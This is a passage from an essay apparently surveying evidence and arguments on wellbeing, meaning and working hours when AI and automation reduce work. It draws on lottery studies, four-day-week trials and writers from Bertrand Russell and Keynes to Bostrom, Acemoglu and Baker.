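Retirement is an encouraging example, but it comes late in life, people have decades to prepare for it, and many of their friends retire at about the same time. Retirees also tend to feel they have earned it. A 30-year-old whose occupation disappears has none of these advantages. Comparisons between countries with different pension rules also indicate that early retirement causes memory and other mental abilities to decline.

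Volunteering seems to replace some of what a job provided, and studies of older adults find benefits from as little as an hour a week. People who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to volunteer, so the true effect is probably smaller than it looks. Still, if an hour or two a week helps at all, people may need far less organised activity than a full-time job gives them.

### Lottery winners and people given cash

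Lotteries hand out money by chance, so winners should resemble other players in most respects. In several American and Swedish studies, with average prizes from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that people value work for more than the pay. That is a fair reading for the multimillionaires, but most 35-year-olds couldn't retire on $400,000. Instead of quitting, many Swedish winners cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. Over a lifetime, winners spend about 11% of the money on time off.

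The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes raised winners' life satisfaction, and the gain had not faded, but the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Since winners got both money and some extra leisure, the survey can't show which of them helped. Winners who give up work also have friends who are busy working during the day, which would not be true if everyone had stopped working.

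In a trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The $1,000 group worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They were also less stressed and had better mental health in the first year, but these differences had disappeared by the second.

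An hour or two a week is much too small a change to show the effects of too much leisure, and people who know the payments will end have good reason to keep their jobs. Chan and colleagues conclude that income alone would be "highly insufficient" for wellbeing in an automated economy, but they left trials of this kind out of their survey. The OpenResearch results are consistent with that conclusion but are only weak evidence for it.

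### Shorter weeks on full pay

Trials of a four-day week show what happens when people who may have too little free time get more of it. The largest, published by the sociologist Wen Fan and colleagues in 2025, followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries who moved to a shorter week on the same pay for six months. They worked about five fewer hours a week on average and reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. The 285 employees at companies that kept their usual hours reported no such change. Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, add that people whose hours fell further benefited more, and that better sleep and less fatigue accounted for part of the improvement.

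The gains were still there twelve months after the start, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. But the companies had volunteered. HealthDay points out that they were already interested in shorter hours and may have cared more than most about their staff. They also spent about eight weeks beforehand cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, which might make employees happier even in a five-day week. And everyone who filled in the questionnaire had a reason to want the trial to succeed. Armitage and colleagues are now running a British trial that adds sleep monitors, blood tests and brain scans to the questionnaires.

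Better-designed studies also find benefits, at least for large cuts in hours. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of shorter hours on full pay. The strongest evidence came from Sweden, where researchers chose public-sector workplaces at random to cut the week from about 39 hours to 29 for 18 months. Employees at these workplaces slept better and felt less stressed than those at the other workplaces. The employers received money to hire extra staff, so employees did not have to do the same work in less time.

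France cut its standard working week by law from 39 hours to 35, with mixed results for health. In one study, blue-collar workers at the national electricity and gas companies rated their health slightly worse afterwards. Another study found that the law worsened self-rated health among young men and improved it among young women. The French cut was much smaller than the Swedish one, but it applied to companies that would never have volunteered for a trial.

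Only part of the time freed from work became leisure. On working days, the Swedish employees worked about two hours less and had 53 minutes more for rest and other recovery. They also did more housework. In several of the studies that Utzet and colleagues reviewed, women took on more housework and care. Women at a Belgian organisation who went from 36 hours a week to 30 also did more housework, but they felt less stressed by it and had more leisure.

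None of these trials went below about 28 hours a week, so they don't show how people would feel working Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues came closer in a 2019 study that followed more than 70,000 British adults as they moved in and out of jobs of different lengths. Eight hours or less of paid work a week brought most of the mental health benefit of having a job. If that holds generally, sharing out the remaining work as Keynes proposed could preserve much of what people get from working, even with a very short week.

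### When other people stop working too

The people in these studies all live in societies where most working-age adults have jobs or want them. Unemployment may hurt less when it is common. In a British study that Chan and colleagues cite, unemployment harmed people's wellbeing less if their partner, other adults in the household or many people in the region were also out of work. Automation that removed most jobs at once might therefore cause less shame than automation that removed a few, though people who still had jobs might worry more about losing them.

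In Marienthal, almost the whole village was unemployed together and the villagers still lost heart, so sharing unemployment with everyone around you may not protect you from its effects. However, the villagers were very poor, and work was still normal in villages a short walk away. When the researchers had schoolchildren write essays about unemployment, some from those neighbouring villages wrote that they were glad their parents still had jobs.

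Unlike Marienthal, the Gulf states are rich. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, where pay was good and workloads were light. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees report being happier than private-sector employees. This suggests people can do well with undemanding work, but these citizens still had a job title and a workplace to go to. Researchers have yet to study a society in which most adults have enough money, no job and no expectation of getting one.

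## Arguments about meaning without work and who should get the time saved

Evidence about today's workers cannot show whether people would find their lives meaningful without work, or who ought to get the time that machines save. Philosophers and economists have therefore had to rely on arguments, some of which predate computers.

### The four-hour day

*In Praise of Idleness* (1932), by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, argues for far more leisure. Russell thought people worked too much because they believed work was virtuous. In his account, for most of history a hard-working family could produce little more than it needed, and warriors and priests took the surplus. At first they used force, but later they found it easier to teach peasants that hard work was a duty. Russell thought modern machinery had made this ethic pointless. He proposed that four hours' work a day should entitle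 a person to the necessities and elementary comforts of life.

He took the First World War as proof that four hours of work a day would be enough. Huge numbers of people had left ordinary production to fight or make munitions, yet he thought unskilled workers on the Allied side had lived better than before or since. He dismissed borrowing as an explanation, because nobody can eat a loaf that does not yet exist. That argument holds for the world as a whole, but Britons could eat bread made from American wheat and pay for it later. His conclusion is easier to defend today, when an hour of work produces far more.

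Russell conceded that people who have worked long hours all their lives will be bored if they suddenly have nothing to do. He thought people have to learn to use leisure well, so education should last longer and aim partly to give them interests they can enjoy. These didn't have to be highbrow, and one of his examples was peasant dancing. He believed city people had settled for passive pleasures, such as the cinema and the radio, because work used up their energy, and he expected them to take up active ones again if they worked shorter hours.

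The evidence for that prediction is mixed. The unemployed men of Marienthal became less active, though they were also poor, and the Swedish employees on shorter days used much of the extra time to rest. But neither group had the kind of education Russell wanted, so these cases don't show whether such an education would work.

### Striving and enjoying

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook's warning, returned to the subject in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks that within a few decades machines may do essentially all routine physical and mental work more cheaply than people. Many people who expect this support a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult whether or not they work. Russell points out that the proposal assumes most people can enjoy things directly and don't always need to strive for some future goal, a distinction Keynes had drawn.

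He doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. He thinks lasting fulfilment usually comes from pursuing a purpose against obstacles, which is why climbing Everest is different from taking a helicopter to the top. He therefore thinks most people will be better off with something useful to do. Once machines do the routine work, people can still offer their humanity, as therapists, tutors, companions and carers, or by helping others to appreciate music, gardening or video games.

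Childcare and similar work often pays badly now. Stuart Russell contrasts childcare with orthopaedic surgery, which is well paid and respected because centuries of research have taught surgeons how to fix bones. People know far less about how to make another person's life go better. He wants a science of human flourishing to supply that knowledge, and expects it to take decades to build.

This plan would give people an income and the sense that somebody needs them. Its weakness is that it depends on customers preferring a human helper even when a machine is cheaper and more skilful. He argues that people understand one another's feelings from their own experience, but warns that humanlike machines easily fool us. He would hesitate to let machines into these roles at all.

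### Would a challenge still matter if a machine could do it better?

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019), a law lecturer in Galway, thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they enjoy it, and would like machines to take it over sooner. He worries more about the automation of the rest of life. Machines may block human achievement, distract and manipulate people, make the world harder to understand, and leave people as passive recipients of wellbeing who no longer change anything themselves. A scientist who keeps a full salary while an AI system makes all the discoveries has still lost the chance to achieve something.

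One remedy is for people to keep up with machines by merging with them. As the Dublin Review of Books explains, Danaher rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still demand a life of work. He prefers a life of inventing and playing games, often in virtual worlds. He denies that this would mean giving up on reality, since he thinks much of what people call real is already virtual.

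The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers a more extreme situation and asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, contrasts this with a world that only lacks jobs, where people would still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn a language. For that world Bostrom recommends a culture of leisure, with education in hobbies, the arts, sport and conversation, much as Bertrand Russell did. In the post-instrumental world, tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit a language directly into their brains. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* notes that even parenting loses some of its point if an AI nanny would bring up the child better.

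Bostrom is still optimistic. He argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges. He also suggests that a life can be meaningful if a person loves and appreciates what is good, even if they produce none of it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning, or shows that his theory is better than rivals such as the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's, which requires a meaningful life to produce something of value.

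The need for purpose may be partly a habit of rich Western academics. Bayesian Investor, in a blog review titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), thinks Bostrom should have emphasized more that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If so, later generations might not miss having a purpose, though this would not help people who already build their lives around being useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people should want to replace poor work with better work instead of getting rid of effort. He gives the example of a computer game that programmers keep making easier because winning seems to be the point. They end up with a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever, which nobody wants to play. In his view, a good challenge needs real effort, real opponents and a real chance of losing. But he makes an exception for goals where the result matters most. A researcher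 who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should accept one from a superintelligence at once, because the patients' suffering matters far more than the researcher's enjoyment.

This exception helps to show which challenges would survive. People still play chess although computers beat the best players decades ago, and they run marathons although cars are faster. A better machine does not spoil these activities, because nobody needed the result. Cancer researchers do want the result, so a machine that gets it first takes away their main reason to try. They could continue their research as a hobby, but it would be a different activity.

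Games can therefore replace the difficulty of a job more easily than they can replace the knowledge that someone depends on you. They also work better with other people. Consulting a computer during a chess match would cheat the opponent, so players don't do it, but someone learning Greek alone could take the instant version whenever it got difficult.

Personal relationships may be harder to replace than Bostrom's example of parenting suggests. An AI nanny might be better at calming a child, but the child may still want a particular parent. Similarly, a friend who visits you in hospital doesn't have to be the best available visitor to matter to you. If that is right, many people would still have something to offer that others want, even if machines did every task better. This would be less comfort to people without close family or friends.

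### Satisfying jobs are exposed too

Meaning would be less of a problem if machines took only the jobs that people dislike, and earlier forecasts suggested something close to that. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) checked whether that pattern still holds for generative AI. They used a Payscale survey of 2.7 million people, conducted between 2013 and 2015, to score 417 occupations. Each score was the average of the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They then compared the scores with two estimates, from 2013 and 2023, of which jobs computers could automate.

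By the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs scored about 17 points out of 100 lower than the least automatable. By the 2023 estimates, which cover large language models, the most exposed jobs scored about 5 points higher than the least exposed. This second relationship is very weak, since exposure explains 1% of the variation in scores, while automatability in the 2013 estimates explained 27%. It is safer to conclude that satisfying jobs no longer seem protected than that AI threatens them most.

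O'Neill and colleagues write that AI now threatens to automate tasks in professions such as teaching and therapy, but their measure can't show that it will replace teachers or therapists. A task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A teacher who spends half as long on marking might have more time for pupils and like the job better, or might get twice as many pupils. The measure also doesn't show whether the exposed tasks are the ones people enjoy. The older of the two estimates instead gives the probability that computers could take over a whole occupation, so the change between them may not be entirely due to new technology.

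### Better jobs or fewer hours

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that society should steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. They object to "so-so" automation, which removes jobs without raising productivity much. Their example is the self-service checkout. It saves the shop a cashier's wages, but the customers do the scanning, which takes up some of their free time.

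Acemoglu and Johnson also think people need to contribute. In passages from their book quoted in Spencer's *AI, automation and the lightening of work* (2024), they say people are more satisfied and more engaged with their community "when they are contributing value to society". They call a basic income "defeatist" because it accepts a future with less work, which they think society can still avoid. They would prefer a stronger safety net and more "meaningful, well-paying jobs". Their programme includes stronger worker organisations, training, tax reform and subsidies for technology that helps workers.

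Spencer, an economist at Leeds, complains that this long list leaves out shorter hours. He agrees that work can be meaningful and criticises post-work writers, who want to abolish work, for forgetting this. But he thinks workers also want time away from their jobs, and that even so-so automation is worth having if it spares them drudgery. He wants AI to shorten working hours and give people better tasks. He thinks this will require workers to own more of the economy, because he believes owners will otherwise use the technology to raise profits.

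Spencer has the stronger argument about hours. If people need a job for their wellbeing, that is a reason to keep them employed, but not necessarily full-time. If the British study of very short jobs is right, one day of work a week may be nearly enough. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept much shorter weeks without giving up their view of work. Their dismissal of a basic income also depends on their belief that society can redirect AI. If machines become better than people at nearly everything, employers may have few human jobs left to improve.

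### Layoffs or a shorter week

In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok treats 40% unemployment and a three-day week as the same thing. The total amount of work is the same, since 100 people working three days do as much as 60 people working five, but with 40% unemployment the other 40 people would have no job.

Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, argues that even a huge rise in productivity need not destroy jobs, because countries can shorten the working year. Baker, an American economist, doubts that AI will bring such a rise. He starts with 150 million Americans working 1,800 hours a year each, or 270 billion hours in total, and says that if productivity rose by a third, they could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 each. That would actually take a rise of a half. A rise of a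 third would leave about 202 billion hours, or 1,350 each. His argument still holds, because Germans already work about 1,350 hours a year.

Bertrand Russell had explained why employers might not choose this option. He imagined a factory where an invention doubles the number of pins each worker can make, though the world needs no more pins. Everyone could work four hours instead of eight, but in practice, he thought, half the workers would lose their jobs. Adding some wages to his example shows why. Suppose the factory has 100 workers on $20 an hour:

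| | Workers | Hours a day | Daily pay each | Daily wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 100 | 8 | $160 | $16,000 |
| Shorter day, same daily pay | 100 | 4 | $160 | $16,000 |
| Shorter day, same hourly pay | 100 | 4 | $80 | $8,000 |
| Half the workers laid off | 50 | 8 | $160 | $8,000 |

Workers would prefer a shorter day at the same daily pay, but that costs the employer twice as much as laying off half of them. A generous employer could afford it only until a rival made the layoffs and cut its prices. Fortune reports that companies are not sending people home early even where AI has cut eight hours of work to as little as two.

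Workers can change this if they have enough bargaining power, especially when a union covers every factory in the industry, so that none can undercut the others. Baker's *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026) calls unions the most important institution for sharing gains. Roughly a third of American private-sector workers belonged to one in the 1950s, and fast productivity growth between 1947 and 1973 raised living standards for most people. But the American working week shortened only slowly in those years, so workers seem to have taken most of their share as pay. Unions' power also depends on employers needing their members, so a strike would threaten very little if AI did nearly all the work.

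A law can apply to every employer in a country. Gaspard (2024), in a statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce, proposed spreading work by extending overtime pay to more employees, strengthening paid leave and lowering the number of hours that counts as full-time. Overtime pay makes it cheaper to hire another person than to keep existing staff late. A lower full-time threshold could give people on short weeks the benefits of a full-time job, though some employers might respond by keeping staff just below it.

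An income that does not depend on a job would also let people turn down long hours without risking poverty. An essay on Keynes in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that technological unemployment can become leisure only once losing a job no longer means losing an income. It also warns of an "illiberal lazy society", in which governments keep people fed and entertained so that they stop asking for political freedom.

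The main objection to shortening hours by law is that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed, so a country can't simply divide it among more people. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay makes each hour 25% more expensive. Unless workers produce that much more per hour, employers may hire fewer people or replace them with machines sooner. France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, mostly without cutting monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz later found that people who had been working 40 hours were more likely to lose their jobs than people already working slightly shorter weeks.

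The objection is weaker if hours fall only as fast as productivity rises. In Baker's example, with the arithmetic corrected, workers could produce the same output in 1,350 hours for the same yearly pay, so labour would cost no more per unit of output. But all of them would take the whole gain as time, even those who would have preferred a third more pay. Bertrand Russell suggested that Soviet Russia should reduce hours gradually and let people vote at each stage for more leisure or more goods, though the minority would still have to accept the majority's choice.
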